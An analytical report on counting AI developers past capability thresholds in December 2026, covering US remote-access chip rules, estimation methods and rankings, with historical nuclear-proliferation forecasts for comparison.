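### Chinese developers and the rule on remote access

The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022, but until recently a Chinese company could usually rent the same chips in another country. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs American export controls, had concluded in 2009 that selling computing power over a network was not an export. It reaffirmed that position in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?*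 (2026) describes how data centres in South-East Asia and the Middle East built businesses on that position, renting chips to customers who were not allowed to import them.

The Chinese company iFlyTek rented access to Nvidia's A100 chips through third parties, an early example described in CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update*. By 2026 remote access had become "a path of least resistance" for restricted companies, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape*. Neither source gives a total for how much computing power Chinese developers rent, so a forecaster who estimates their computing power from the chips in China will underestimate it by an unknown amount.

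BIS closed much of this route on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a company now needs a licence to export advanced chips if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The rule applies worldwide, and it also covers data centres that take on such customers after the chips have arrived.

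Computing power is significant if it exceeds 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's total processing performance is its peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 has about 15,800 units, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. Running at 40% of peak speed for 100 days, 760 H100s could perform 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP, about a fortieth of a 10^26 FLOP training run.

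A Chinese developer that wanted 29,000 chips without a licence would have to split them among at least 38 data centres. Even that would probably fail, because the rule adds together data centres that share work over a network, and a training run spread over several sites would have to share work this way.

The limit does much less to stop people from running models. By the earlier estimate, Kimi K3 needs at least three eight-chip servers at 4 bits per parameter. A data centre could supply its Chinese customers with 95 such servers, enough for about 30 copies, and stay within the limit. The rule could therefore reduce the number of Chinese builders and followers, but will barely change the number of operators.

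The rule's effect on training depends on enforcement. Data centres that already provide significant computing power to these customers have 90 days to get a licence, or they may lose access to future exports. That threat is serious only for companies that plan to buy more American chips. Data centres must also investigate whether anyone in an embargoed country directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) illustrates why this matters with the case of Megaspeed, which American policymakers are investigating. Megaspeed reportedly made $12 billion of deals for Nvidia chips, and some of the chips may have ended up in China. BIS also began requiring licences for chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk of diversion.

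BIS may have attached the condition to chip exports because its legal power over renting is uncertain. The 2018 export control law does not explicitly mention remote access, according to Senator McCormick's office (2025). In January 2026, the House voted 369 to 22 for a bill that would add it (Caixin Global, *US House Passes Bill to Curb China's Cloud Access to AI Chips*, 2026). The Senate had not voted on the bill as of July.

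The rule came too late to affect any model released by early December. Chinese developers keep the models they trained on rented chips, and they have computing power at home, including some American chips. A January 2026 rule (Federal Register, 2026) sets conditions for licensed chip sales to China. One condition is that the buyer must screen its customers so that it does not give prohibited parties remote access.

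### Identifying the customers

Governments could count renters directly if cloud companies reported them. In January 2024 the U.S. Department of Commerce (2024) proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of every foreign customer and report any whose purchase could lead to a large AI model with abilities useful for cyberattacks (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Commerce Department Proposes KYC AI Rules for IaaS*, 2024). *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024), an entry in the AI policy database AGORA, lists the rule as proposed but not enacted.

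Even if the rule had been in force, it would have counted only some renters. It covered foreign customers of American companies, so the government would not have learned about an American group renting at home or a Chinese group renting from a Malaysian company. A newer bill, the Cloud Security Act of June 2026, would let cloud companies report suspected misuse voluntarily (*US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026) describes its aims). Voluntary reports might help investigators find particular customers, but nobody could use them to estimate the number of renters.

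### Hosted users compared with operators

Someone who rents chips can choose which model to run on them, but a hosted user never has the weights. The difference shows most clearly when somebody withdraws the service:

| Actor | Who can cut it off | What it still has |
|---|---|---|
| Builder on rented chips | The cloud company | Its weights, methods and staff |
| Operator on its own chips | No supplier | The weights and the chips |
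| Operator on rented chips | The cloud company | The weights |
| Hosted user | The developer or the company that hosts the model | Saved outputs |

An operator that rents chips is nearly as independent as one that owns them. If a cloud company closes the operator's account, the operator can load the same weights onto another company's machines, and Sarı's 75 providers give it many alternatives. The cloud company can see how many chips the operator uses and for how long, but doesn't normally read what the operator asks the model.

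People who use hosted models often have a stronger model than people who run open-weight models themselves, since the best closed models are months ahead of the best open-weight ones on most tests of cyberattack skill. Hosted models also require no hardware or technical staff from the user, so an amateur with an account can use a model that needs several servers to run. But the user has to work within the provider's safeguards, and the provider can examine the requests.

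Providers miss some misuse. Distillers have used thousands of fraudulent accounts, and some attackers have bought resold access. Because one organisation can hold thousands of accounts and several organisations can share a single account, the number of accounts is a poor estimate of the number of hosted users and can be too high or too low.

Control can also be divided between two companies. Microsoft and Amazon run OpenAI's models on their own cloud services, and Epoch AI notes that OpenAI shares in the revenue but has no operational control of the chips. At the end of 2025, these chips may have added about 25% to the computing power OpenAI used. OpenAI might need its partners' cooperation to cut off a customer everywhere.

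### How a provider sets the number of users

In a restricted release, the provider decides how many organisations can use the model. Anthropic has offered its Mythos models only to selected customers, so it could double the number with access or reduce it to none. All those customers therefore count as one decision-maker in an agreement to withhold the capability.

The number of customers still matters for misuse. Suppose each approved customer has an independent 1% chance a year of letting an outsider use its access, through a dishonest employee or a stolen password. The chance that at least one does so in a year is 39% with 50 customers and 99% with 500. But the provider can close the account when it notices, and the outsider has no copy of the model.

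A provider can restrict only its own model, so its control over a capability ends when someone else publishes a model with the same ability. Anthropic's control over Mythos 5's level of cyber skill lasted about five months, until Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. During those months, defenders among Anthropic's customers had time to find and repair flaws, and the restriction probably kept the capability from many attackers.

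Z.ai chose for itself when to end the staged release of GLM-5.3, but Anthropic's control ended because of a decision at another company.

In early December, GPT-6 Astra could solve AISI's hardest range and Kimi K3.1 Pro could not, so providers still controlled access to that ability. Unless someone has an unpublished or stolen model that is as good, outsiders can get the ability only through a provider that can monitor them and close their accounts.

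## Estimating the number in December 2026

An estimate of the number of capable actors needs a definite capability threshold and a date, because changing either can double the answer. The procedure has six steps:

1. Choose a test score or task that marks the threshold, and a date.
2. List every organisation that might have a model past the threshold, including those with enough money and chips but no published results.
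3. Put each one in a class: builder, follower, operator or hosted user.
4. Estimate how many organisations the list misses.
5. Work out which organisations depend on the same owner, investor, cloud company, government or source model.
6. Report a range, along with the choices that produced it.

Most published totals stop at the second step. The OECD, for example, counts 47 language-model developers without applying a threshold or correcting for hidden or dependent organisations.

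### Estimating how many names a list misses

To estimate how many fish live in a lake, ecologists catch some, mark them, release them and then see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. This method, called capture-recapture, also works with two lists of organisations. Suppose the first list has n₁ names, the second has n₂, and m names are on both. The second list has then found a fraction m/n₁ of the organisations on the first. If it has found the same fraction of all N organisations, n₂/N equals m/n₁, so

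N = n₁ × n₂ ÷ m

Two lists of 20 and 15 names that share 12 give an estimated total of 20 × 15 ÷ 12 = 25 organisations. The lists contain 23 different names, so about two organisations are missing from both. With lists this short, the true total could be anywhere from 23 to about 28, even if chance is the only source of error.

The formula assumes that being on one list does not make an organisation more likely to be on the other. Lists of AI developers rarely meet this condition, because the people who compile them read the same announcements and check the same leaderboards. Suppose 25 organisations publicise their work. One researcher finds 20 of them, another independently finds 15, and 12 names appear on both lists, so the formula gives 25. If ten more organisations work in secret and neither researcher can find them, the formula still gives 25, although the true total is 35.

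Uneven publicity causes a similar error even when no organisation is completely hidden. Suppose there are 20 famous organisations, each with a 90% chance of appearing on any list, and 20 obscure ones, each with a 10% chance. Two lists will have about 20 names each and share about 16, which gives an estimate of about 24 instead of the actual 40. Lists with different specialities cause the opposite error. A list of mostly American developers and a list of mostly Chinese ones share few names, so the formula overestimates the total.

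Using both of the main public indices of AI models adds little to the estimate, because both cover models that outsiders can test and would miss a developer that shows its model to nobody. Epoch AI gives scores above 148 to models that nine developers released in the first half of 2026: Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Moonshot, OpenAI, xAI and Z.ai. All nine also appear in *AI Model Ranking (LLM Leaderboard)*, a website that copies scores from the testing company Artificial Analysis every day. When every name on a shorter list is also on a longer one, the formula gives the length of the longer list, so it would imply that nobody is missing even if a developer had kept its model secret.

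A better second list would come from a different kind of evidence, such as chip purchases, electricity contracts or job advertisements. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) takes this approach to computing power, but so far it covers only five American companies, partly because Epoch AI's researchers know the American industry better.

### State programmes, secretive start-ups and internal models

Governments have good reasons to hide an AI programme, and the chips would not necessarily reveal it. With cooling and networking, each H100 draws roughly 1.4 kilowatts, so the 29,000 needed for a 100-day run of 10^26 FLOP would draw about 40 megawatts, as much as many ordinary data centres. Recruiting would be harder to hide, because a programme near the frontier needs experienced researchers, and other laboratories would notice if dozens of them left and stopped publishing.

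A government can also get a capable model without training one, by stealing the weights or by taking control of a company in its own country. Taking control leaves the number of actors the same but changes who makes the decisions.

Some start-ups spend years on research before they release anything. Safe Superintelligence, which Ilya Sutskever co-founded after leaving OpenAI in 2024, had raised about $3 billion by April 2025 without releasing a model. At October's rental price, that would rent enough chips for about 15 runs of 10^26 FLOP, although much of the money would go to staff and experiments. Thinking Machines, also started by former OpenAI staff, raised $2 billion in July 2025. Its first model in *AI Model Ranking (LLM Leaderboard)* dates from July 2026, so for a year its funding was much better evidence of what it could do than test scores.

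Even well-known developers can be missing from a ranking. At the end of October 2026, the same ranking had no scored model from Microsoft or ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. In June 2025, ByteDance was already on Epoch AI's list of developers with models above 10^25 FLOP.

A laboratory that keeps a model for internal use is usually on the list already, but it may have passed a higher threshold than its public models have. Public scores can also understate a released model. Mozilla points out that Artificial Analysis scored Claude Fable 5 as a deployed system with fallbacks, in which another model can take over some requests. Anthropic's staff may be able to get more out of Fable 5 than its customers can.

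### Which organisations decide together

Organisations can depend on one another in several ways, and only some of these justify counting them as one actor:

| What they share | What the shared party can do | How to count them |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Stop training, withhold a model or publish it | As one actor |
| Investor with a minority stake | Withhold future funding | Separately, unless the investor has a veto |
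| Cloud company | Stop training runs and hosted services | Separately, but record the supplier |
| Government | Ban a release or take control | As one in a treaty between governments, otherwise separately |
| Source model | Slow the next model by blocking copying | Separately for today's models, perhaps not for future ones |

Ownership is often a matter of degree. InclusionAI, which has its own entry in the ranking, is a laboratory of the Chinese payments company Ant Group. Alibaba, which also develops models, owns about a third of Ant Group. Counting Alibaba and InclusionAI as one actor would overstate Alibaba's control, but they are less independent of each other than companies with no ownership ties.

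Dependence on a source model can be much stronger. Quasar 1.2, from the Spanish company Multiverse Computing, is a modified version of Z.ai's GLM-5.3. It scores 23.1 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, compared with 31.7 for GLM-5.3. Quasar 1.2 passes a threshold of 20, but only because Z.ai published GLM-5.3. On this evidence, Multiverse is an operator and should not be counted as a builder.

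### The effective number of independent actors

When actors influence each other only partly, a forecaster can estimate how many fully independent actors would behave in a similar way. Suppose N actors each make a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to publish a model's weights, and r is the average correlation between the decisions of any two. The correlation is 0 when one actor's decision says nothing about another's and 1 when they always decide the same way. If each decision has variance σ², the average of all N has variance

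σ² × (1 + (N − 1)r) ÷ N

The average of M independent decisions has variance σ²/M. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent actors:

M = N ÷ (1 + (N − 1)r)

Twelve actors with a correlation of 0.3 behave like 12 ÷ 4.3, or about 2.8, independent ones. Even a thousand actors would behave like only about 3.3, because the figure can never exceed 1 divided by the correlation.

The formula gives a sensible answer when the actors form equal groups. If twelve companies belong to three groups of four, and the companies in each group always decide together, each company agrees perfectly with 3 of the other 11. The average correlation is therefore 3/11, and the effective number is exactly 3. But if one group has ten companies and the other two have one each, the effective number falls to 1.4, although three groups still decide separately. Three companies with market shares in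 those proportions would have a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of about 7,083, which also converts to an effective number of 1.4. Both measures give little weight to an actor that stands alone.

The effective number therefore suits questions about how a group behaves on average. If eleven of twelve developers adopt a safety practice, the effective number indicates how much evidence their agreement provides. If all eleven are following one government's instructions, their agreement provides little more evidence than one developer's decision would.

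It is the wrong figure for estimating whether anyone will break ranks. Suppose each of twelve developers has a 10% chance of publishing a dangerous model. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one publishes is 72%. Now suppose there is a 30% chance that they all follow a single decision and a 70% chance that they decide independently. The correlation is 0.3, and the chance that at least one publishes is

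0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 72% = 53%

Using 2.8 independent developers instead gives 25%, less than half the correct figure. A negotiator also cannot use the formula to work out how many signatures an agreement needs.

The value of r is largely a guess. A researcher could estimate it from past decisions, such as which developers published their best models or signed voluntary commitments, but the estimate would be very rough with only a dozen developers and a handful of decisions. The value also varies with the decision. Export rules push all American developers in the same direction, but they may make quite different choices about prices.

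### Two thresholds

The current frontier is a useful threshold for identifying the leaders, and the frontier of six months earlier is useful for measuring how quickly a fixed level of ability has spread. Two indices from Artificial Analysis help define these thresholds. Its Intelligence Index combines nine tests in four equally weighted categories: knowledge work, coding, science, and general knowledge and reasoning. Artificial Analysis says its Progress Index can compare models released years apart. The Progress Index uses item response theory, a method from exam design that estimates test difficulty and model ability together.

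Here a developer counts as being at the current frontier if its best public model is within five points of the leader on the Intelligence Index. The second threshold is a fixed score of 323 on the Progress Index. According to Raschka, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released on 9 June 2026, was the first public model to reach that score.

Most developers' Progress Index scores are harder to come by, so the second threshold needs an equivalent on the Intelligence Index. Two models supply both scores. Claude Fable 5.2 has 368 on the Progress Index and 64.8 on the Intelligence Index, and Kimi K3.1 Pro has 337 and 46.6. A straight line through these points gives

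46.6 − (337 − 323) × (64.8 − 46.6) ÷ (368 − 337) = 38.4

An S-shaped curve through the same two points also gives about 38. The conversion is based on only two models, so the true equivalent could easily be a few points higher or lower.

Neither index measures danger directly. Epoch AI cautions that its index may give a highly specialised model a low score even if it is very capable in its field, and the same is probably true of the Intelligence Index. A count based on general ability could therefore miss a laboratory with a dangerous biological design tool. For a forecaster concerned about cyberattacks, a cyber test would be a better measure. AISI's hardest range would give a count of one, because OpenAI is the only developer whose models have publicly succeeded on it.

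### The organisations past each threshold

The table gives each developer's best Intelligence Index score in the October and November versions of the ranking. Amazon released Ergo on 1 December, too late for either, so its score comes from the conversion.

| Developer | Country | Model | Score | Past which threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | Claude Fable 5.2 | 64.8 | Both |
| OpenAI | US | GPT-6.2 Astra | 62.2 | Both |
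| Google | US | Gemini 4 Neon | 61.5 | Both |
| Meta | US | Muse Wonder Full | 49.9 | June frontier |
| Moonshot | China | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 46.6 | June frontier |
| Alibaba | China | Qwen4 Max | 42.8 | June frontier |
| Amazon | US | Ergo | about 38 | June frontier |
| xAI | US | Grok 4.7 | 35.0 | Neither |
| Tencent | China | Hy4 | 34.6 | Neither |
| DeepSeek | China | V4.1 Flash | 32.5 | Neither |
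| Z.ai | China | GLM-5.3 | 31.7 | Neither |
| Baidu | China | ERNIE 5.5 Flash Preview | 31.3 | Neither |
| Thinking Machines | US | Inkling 2 Small | 30.7 | Neither |

Three developers are at the current frontier, and all three are American. This count does not depend much on the five-point margin. Google is 3.3 points behind Anthropic and Meta is 14.9 points behind, so any margin between those figures gives the same three. That all three are American fits Epoch AI's finding that American developers had built every model at the frontier since 2023.

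Seven developers have passed the June threshold. Five are American and count as builders, because there is no public evidence that any of them relied on a rival's model. Moonshot and Alibaba are followers if the American accusations of distillation are correct. If those two could have reached the threshold without copying, all seven are builders.

Amazon's place in the count is the least secure. The threshold of 323 is Ergo's score, and Fable 5 may have scored higher, so a forecaster who used Fable 5's exact score might leave Amazon out. The conversion matters less for the others, since the equivalent threshold on the Intelligence Index could be anywhere from just above 35.0 to 42.8 without adding or removing any actor.

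On 9 June only Anthropic had a public model past this fixed threshold, so the number rose from one to seven in less than six months. By Epoch AI's index, the number in June was probably two and possibly four. The index gives Claude Fable 5 a score of 161.0 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, released in April, 161.3. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 155.1 and Meta's Muse Spark 154.6, but the uncertainty intervals of both extend past 161.

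The classes differ far more at the June threshold than at the current frontier. Nobody has published the weights of a model at the current frontier, so the three builders are the only operators there, unless someone has stolen a model. Moonshot and Amazon have published the weights of models past the June threshold, so anyone with suitable hardware can be an operator.

Nobody has a list of these operators, but the stock of chips gives a very rough estimate of their number. At the end of 2025 there were about 9.9 million H100-equivalents outside the five best-supplied American developers, enough for 1.2 million eight-chip servers. Each server can run Ergo at 4 bits per parameter. About 12,000 organisations could run it on their own machines if the average owner had 100 servers, or about 1,200 if the average were 1,000. Many more could rent a server for about $22 an hour. The number of potential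 operators is therefore at least in the thousands.

### How the choice of test changes the list

The choice of test can change which developers rank highest. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Leaderboard*, which ranks models by how well they do professional tasks, rated Claude Opus 5.5 at 1,866, Muse Wonder Full at 1,857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro at 1,856. These ratings predate Claude Fable 5.2. Each has a margin of error of more than 20 points, so by that measure Anthropic, Meta and Moonshot were level. That would have put Moonshot, a Chinese developer with an open-weight model, at the frontier. On the Intelligence Index, however, Kimi K3.1 Pro was over 12 points behind Opus 5.5.

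Public tests may also overstate the ability of open-weight models. Epoch AI has seen some evidence that their developers tune them for benchmarks more aggressively than closed developers do. This could affect Moonshot and Amazon, although Kimi K3.1 Pro's strong results on AISI's new cyber ranges suggest that its ability is real.

Changes to an index can be mistaken for changes in the industry. In September, the best open-weight model was three points behind the closed leader on version 4.1.1 of the Intelligence Index, according to Mozilla. On the current version, the gap is 18 points. New closed models account for some of the difference, but Raschka (2026) notes that scores from different versions may also reflect changes in the tests. If the frontier includes every developer within five points of the leader, it included an open-weight developer in September, but the best one is now far outside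 it.

Epoch AI's scores also shift as it adds results, even for models that have not changed. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score fell from 156.6 in the May data to 155.0 in the June data, which is enough to move a developer across a strict threshold.

### Correcting the December count

Public evidence shows that seven developers have passed the June threshold, but several others may have passed it too. xAI is the most likely, since Grok 4.7 is about three points short and the company had 615,000 H100-equivalents a year ago. DeepSeek's best score comes from a small model, V4.1 Flash, which scored 9 points more than the larger V4 Pro from August. A larger model trained with the same improvements might well pass. ByteDance and Microsoft have enough money and chips but no score, and Safe Superintelligence has enough money.

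Secret government programmes are harder to judge. The United States and China both have the resources to reach the June threshold, but companies in each country have already reached it, which makes a separate programme less necessary. Adding five organisations across all these kinds gives a maximum of 12. Leaving out Amazon and adding none gives a minimum of 6. A reasonable central estimate is 9, based on judgement about particular organisations rather than a formula.

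A hidden rival is much less likely at the current frontier, because it would need computing power comparable to OpenAI's and hundreds of experienced staff. Internal models create more uncertainty. If one of the three leaders has an unreleased model far ahead of the other two, only one developer is at the frontier. If Meta or xAI has privately caught up, there may be four. The estimate is therefore three, with a range of one to four.

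The seven known developers are less independent than they look because some have invested in others. Google and Amazon have both invested in Anthropic, which also rents chips from them through cloud contracts. Alibaba has invested in Moonshot, and in February 2026 Amazon committed up to $50 billion to OpenAI. Merging every pair linked by investment would leave three groups: Anthropic with Google, Amazon and OpenAI; Alibaba with Moonshot; and Meta on its own. That goes too far for most purposes, because Google and Anthropic compete directly and a minority investor can rarely stop a release.

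Grouping the seven developers by government would reduce the count to two, because the American government could order five of them to withhold a model and the Chinese government could order the other two to do the same. Neither government could recall the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro or Ergo, so this grouping makes sense for future models but not for counting the operators of existing ones.

The effective number for the seven developers depends mostly on r, their average correlation. Suppose the correlation is 0.5 for developers in the same country and 0.1 for those in different countries. Eleven of the 21 pairs are in the same country, so r is 0.31 and the seven behave like about 2.4 independent actors. If r is 0.1, they behave like 4.4, and if r is 0.5, they behave like 1.8. These correlations are invented, and no published study gives better ones.

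### Comparison with official lists

Official lists of AI developers follow legal criteria, and their totals differ widely from a count of capable actors. Developers can voluntarily sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. The European Commission's first list of signatories, published in August 2025, had 26 names. Four of the seven developers past the June threshold had signed: Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the chapter on safety and security, Meta had refused, and no Chinese company had signed.

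Most of the other signatories were companies with no model near either threshold, including small European start-ups. The list measures willingness to sign and a wish to do business in Europe. Using it for capture-recapture without removing these companies would also inflate the estimate. Seven capable developers and 26 signatories, with four names in common, give an estimate of 46. After removing the signatories below the threshold, the second list has only four names, all of which are on the first, and the estimate falls to seven.

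California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, sets criteria instead of naming companies. It defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or begun to train, a foundation model using more than 10^26 FLOP, counting later fine-tuning. Stricter duties apply to frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue, including that of affiliated companies. New York's RAISE Act followed in December 2025, after the state's governor negotiated amendments that brought it closer to California's law.

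Outsiders cannot say exactly how many developers meet California's criteria. Epoch AI's public records show only xAI and Anthropic above 10^26 FLOP, and Anthropic's figure is speculative, but the true number is probably at least five. Of the five American developers with the most chips at the end of 2025, xAI had the fewest, but it could have performed 10^26 operations in under five days by running all of its chips at 40% of their peak performance.

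The compute criterion may leave out some followers. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP for Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026. Kimi K3.1 Pro would have needed 17 times as much compute for Moonshot to count as a frontier developer in California. DeepSeek used an estimated 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP for V4-Pro, just below the EU's lower threshold of 10^25. GPT-5, a leading American model, would also fall below California's threshold if Epoch AI's speculative estimate of 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP is right.

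The revenue criterion treats companies with similar models differently. Alibaba's online shops bring its revenue far above $500 million, but a start-up's revenue may be lower. Epoch AI found that China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do. Lawmakers have good reasons to spare small companies the cost of compliance, but a small company's model can be just as dangerous as a large one's.

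### How far each choice moves the number

The level of the threshold has the largest effect on the number of developers. It also changes which countries they come from:

| Intelligence Index score | US | China | Other | Total | Accused of distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within five points of the leader | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 38 (June frontier) | 5 | 2 | 0 | 7 | 2 |
| 30 | 7 | 6 | 0 | 13 | 4 |
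| 25 | 7 | 11 | 1 | 19 | 7 |

Lowering the threshold from 38 to 25 adds two American developers, nine Chinese ones and the French company Mistral. An agreement among American companies would cover every developer at the current frontier but only 7 of the 19 above 25. At lower thresholds, more developers depend on other companies' models, so blocking distillation would have a greater effect on how many reach the next threshold. With r at 0.3, the effective number rises only from 2.5 for seven developers to 3.0 for 19.

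Counting a few weeks later also changes the result. At the end of October, five developers had public models past the June threshold. Alibaba became the sixth when it released Qwen4 Max on 16 November, and Amazon the seventh on 1 December. Over the same five weeks, the number of developers above 30 rose from 9 to 13. The group at the current frontier also changed. At the end of September, only Anthropic and OpenAI were within five points of the leading model. Google's best model was 8 points behind, and Google joined the group when it released Gemini 4 Carbon on 28 October.

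Starting from the seven known developers past the June threshold on 3 December, changing one choice at a time gives:

| Change | Number |
|---|---|
| None | 7 |
| Use the current frontier as the threshold | 3 |
| Lower the threshold to 30 | 13 |
| Move the date back to 29 October | 5 |
| Count only builders, if the accusations of distillation are correct | 5 |
| Merge developers linked by investment | 3 |
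| Merge developers under the same government | 2 |
| Allow for hidden and untested developers | Up to 12 |
| Include operators | Thousands |

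## How counts of nuclear-capable states compared with what happened

The seven developers and thousands of potential operators past the June threshold are an upper limit on how many actors will misuse the capability. American officials have counted nuclear-capable states for nearly seventy years, and comparing those counts with what happened shows how far below such a limit the outcome can fall.

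The first coordinated American estimate dates from 1957, according to the National Security Archive (2005). The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had the bomb, and analysts wanted to know which country would be fourth. After France tested a weapon in 1960, they began writing about the "Nth country problem", because nobody knew how many countries would eventually get the bomb.

### The Nth Country Experiment

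In spring 1964 Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, began a secret test of how hard it would be to design a bomb without access to classified information. The National Security Archive (2025) has published what the government has declassified about it. Livermore gave the task to two physicists with new doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn. Robert Selden joined them in March 1965, and Pipkorn left in 1966.

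The physicists had to design a weapon with a "militarily significant" yield that a small country could build in small numbers. They could use published literature and the laboratory's computers, but no classified information. They communicated with their supervising committee only in writing, so that nobody could give them a hint by looking surprised.

They could have finished a Hiroshima-type uranium weapon much sooner, but they chose a plutonium implosion design because it was more efficient, had more potential for development and was a more interesting problem. After about three person-years of work they had a final design, too big for a missile but small enough for an aircraft or a truck. James Frank, an experienced weapons designer at Livermore, told them it would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order as Hiroshima.

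The experiment is good evidence that secrecy about design was a weak barrier by the mid-1960s. It is much weaker evidence about how many countries could have built a bomb. Frank doubted that just any three physicists would have succeeded, because these three were in the top quarter of American physics PhDs. Nobody built the device, and making one takes practical skills that people learn mostly by working alongside others who have them. The Nuclear Museum notes that two reviewers, F.S. Eby and L.S. Germain, wrote a critique of the design, but censors have removed so much of it that outsiders cannot tell how serious the objections were.

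The three physicists who designed the weapon also had no plutonium, and producing it would have required an industrial operation. The Livermore report estimated that a reactor and processing plants able to make 50 kilograms would cost $60 million, plus about $10 million a year for fuel and the salaries of several hundred people.

### The forecasts of 1963

In March 1963, President Kennedy said he was "haunted by the feeling" that there might be 10 nuclear powers by 1970 instead of 4, and 15 or 20 by 1975 (Kennedy, 1963, *The President's News Conference*). He then spoke of a president in the 1970s facing a world in which 15, 20 or 25 nations might have nuclear weapons.

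Six states had nuclear weapons in 1970, if Israel had one by then, as most historians believe. India's test in 1974 made seven. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) lists nine in January 2026: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel. That is still below Kennedy's figure for 1970, more than sixty years after the warning.

Kennedy drew on a secret memo that his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, had sent him a month earlier. Lavoy (2004) reproduces the memo's estimates in *Predicting Nuclear Proliferation*. McNamara thought that eight more states might acquire nuclear weapons by 1973, and that many others could follow as the cost fell by a factor of two to five, which is an example of the access effect.

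The intelligence agencies were less alarmed. In June 1963 the CIA's *Likelihood and Consequences of a Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons Systems* also identified eight countries, besides the four existing nuclear powers, that could build an operational nuclear force within ten years. But the agencies believed only China had started a weapons programme, and that Israel would probably try. They expected no widespread proliferation over the decade, because political and military motives would matter more than wealth or technical skill.

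The table lists the CIA's eight countries with McNamara's judgements about each.

| Country | Years to a first test | Motivation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 0–1 | High | Tested in 1964 |
| Canada | 1–2 | Very low | Never built one |
| Israel | 2–3 | Moderate to high | Probably armed by the late 1960s |
| Sweden | 2–3 | Unclear | Never built one |
| West Germany | 4–5 | Moderate | Never built one |
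| India | 4–5 | Low, but depends on China | Tested in 1974 |
| Italy | 5–6 | Low | Never built one |
| Japan | 5–6 | Very low, but depends on China | Never built one |

Two of the eight built weapons within the ten years, and India followed a year later. Motivation was a better guide than technical readiness. Canada was closer to a bomb than any country except China but chose not to build one, while the two countries with the strongest motives both did. Motivation alone was not enough, though. McNamara also rated Egypt's motivation as moderate to high, but thought it would need over ten years to build a weapon, and it never built one.

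McNamara's table also left out Pakistan and North Korea, which both have nuclear weapons today. In 1966 the agencies named Pakistan and South Africa among the countries most likely to want the bomb, but judged that both would need substantial outside help. South Africa later made six weapons, then dismantled them after ending its programme in 1989. Forecasters had concentrated on rich industrial countries, most of which did not build weapons, and underestimated what a determined government could do in a poorer or more isolated country.

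### Nuclear latency

Political scientists say a country has nuclear latency if it could build a nuclear weapon but has not. Fuhrmann and Tkach (2015), in *Almost nuclear*, found that 31 countries had the capacity to build a bomb at some time between 1939 and 2012, and that only 10 of them did.

Fuhrmann and Tkach counted a country as having latent nuclear capacity if it had at least one working enrichment or reprocessing plant. A bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and making either is the hardest step. Natural uranium is only about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, according to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm. An enrichment plant raises that percentage, while a reprocessing plant separates plutonium from used reactor fuel.

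The researchers started with the 69 countries that had built a research reactor and searched published sources on each. They required at least two independent sources before adding a plant, and at least five before concluding that a country had never pursued one. They found 241 plants. The definition is broad, since about 40% of the plants were only laboratory-scale and some of the countries counted could have made only tiny amounts of material.

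Other definitions give very different totals. Counting every country with a civil nuclear programme gives as many as 69, and counting only unarmed countries with large-scale plants gives 5. One index based on general industrial and scientific capacity gave Colombia and Peru its top score for 2001, although neither could make the material for a bomb. Greenpeace claimed in 2005 that 35 to 40 countries could build nuclear weapons within months, which the political scientist Scott Sagan criticised as clearly misleading.

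The count also depends on the date, as it does for AI developers. The total of 31 includes every country that ever qualified, but at most 22 had working plants in any one year. The number of armed states depends on the definition too. *Atomic Ambiguity* puts those "once or currently armed" at thirteen. The extra three are presumably Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine, which had Soviet weapons on their territory after 1991 but had not built them.

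### Why most capable states stopped

The data of Fuhrmann and Tkach allow a rough breakdown of where countries dropped out:

| Stage reached | Countries | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Built a research reactor | 69 | |
| Built an enrichment or reprocessing plant | 31 | 45% |
| Used such a plant for military purposes | 22 | 71% |
| Built nuclear weapons | 10 | 45% |

The usual explanation for the shortfall is that fissile material is scarce. This helps explain the first drop, from 69 countries to 31, though the 38 countries that dropped out may not all have been blocked, since many had no reason to want a plant to produce the material. Scarcity doesn't explain why 21 countries that could produce at least some of it never built a weapon.

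Lack of motive explains more of the later drops. Nine of the 31 countries used their plants only for civilian purposes, and none of those nine built a bomb. American intelligence analysts concluded in a 1985 review of past forecasts that governments had weaker incentives to build than forecasters once thought. Latency may itself reduce the incentive. Fuhrmann and Tkach found that latent states were nearly 40% less likely to be the target of a military dispute, other things being equal. They call this result preliminary and have not shown that latency is the cause. In an interview with War on the Rocks, Fuhrmann argued that a country can gain some of the benefits of deterrence without building the weapon.

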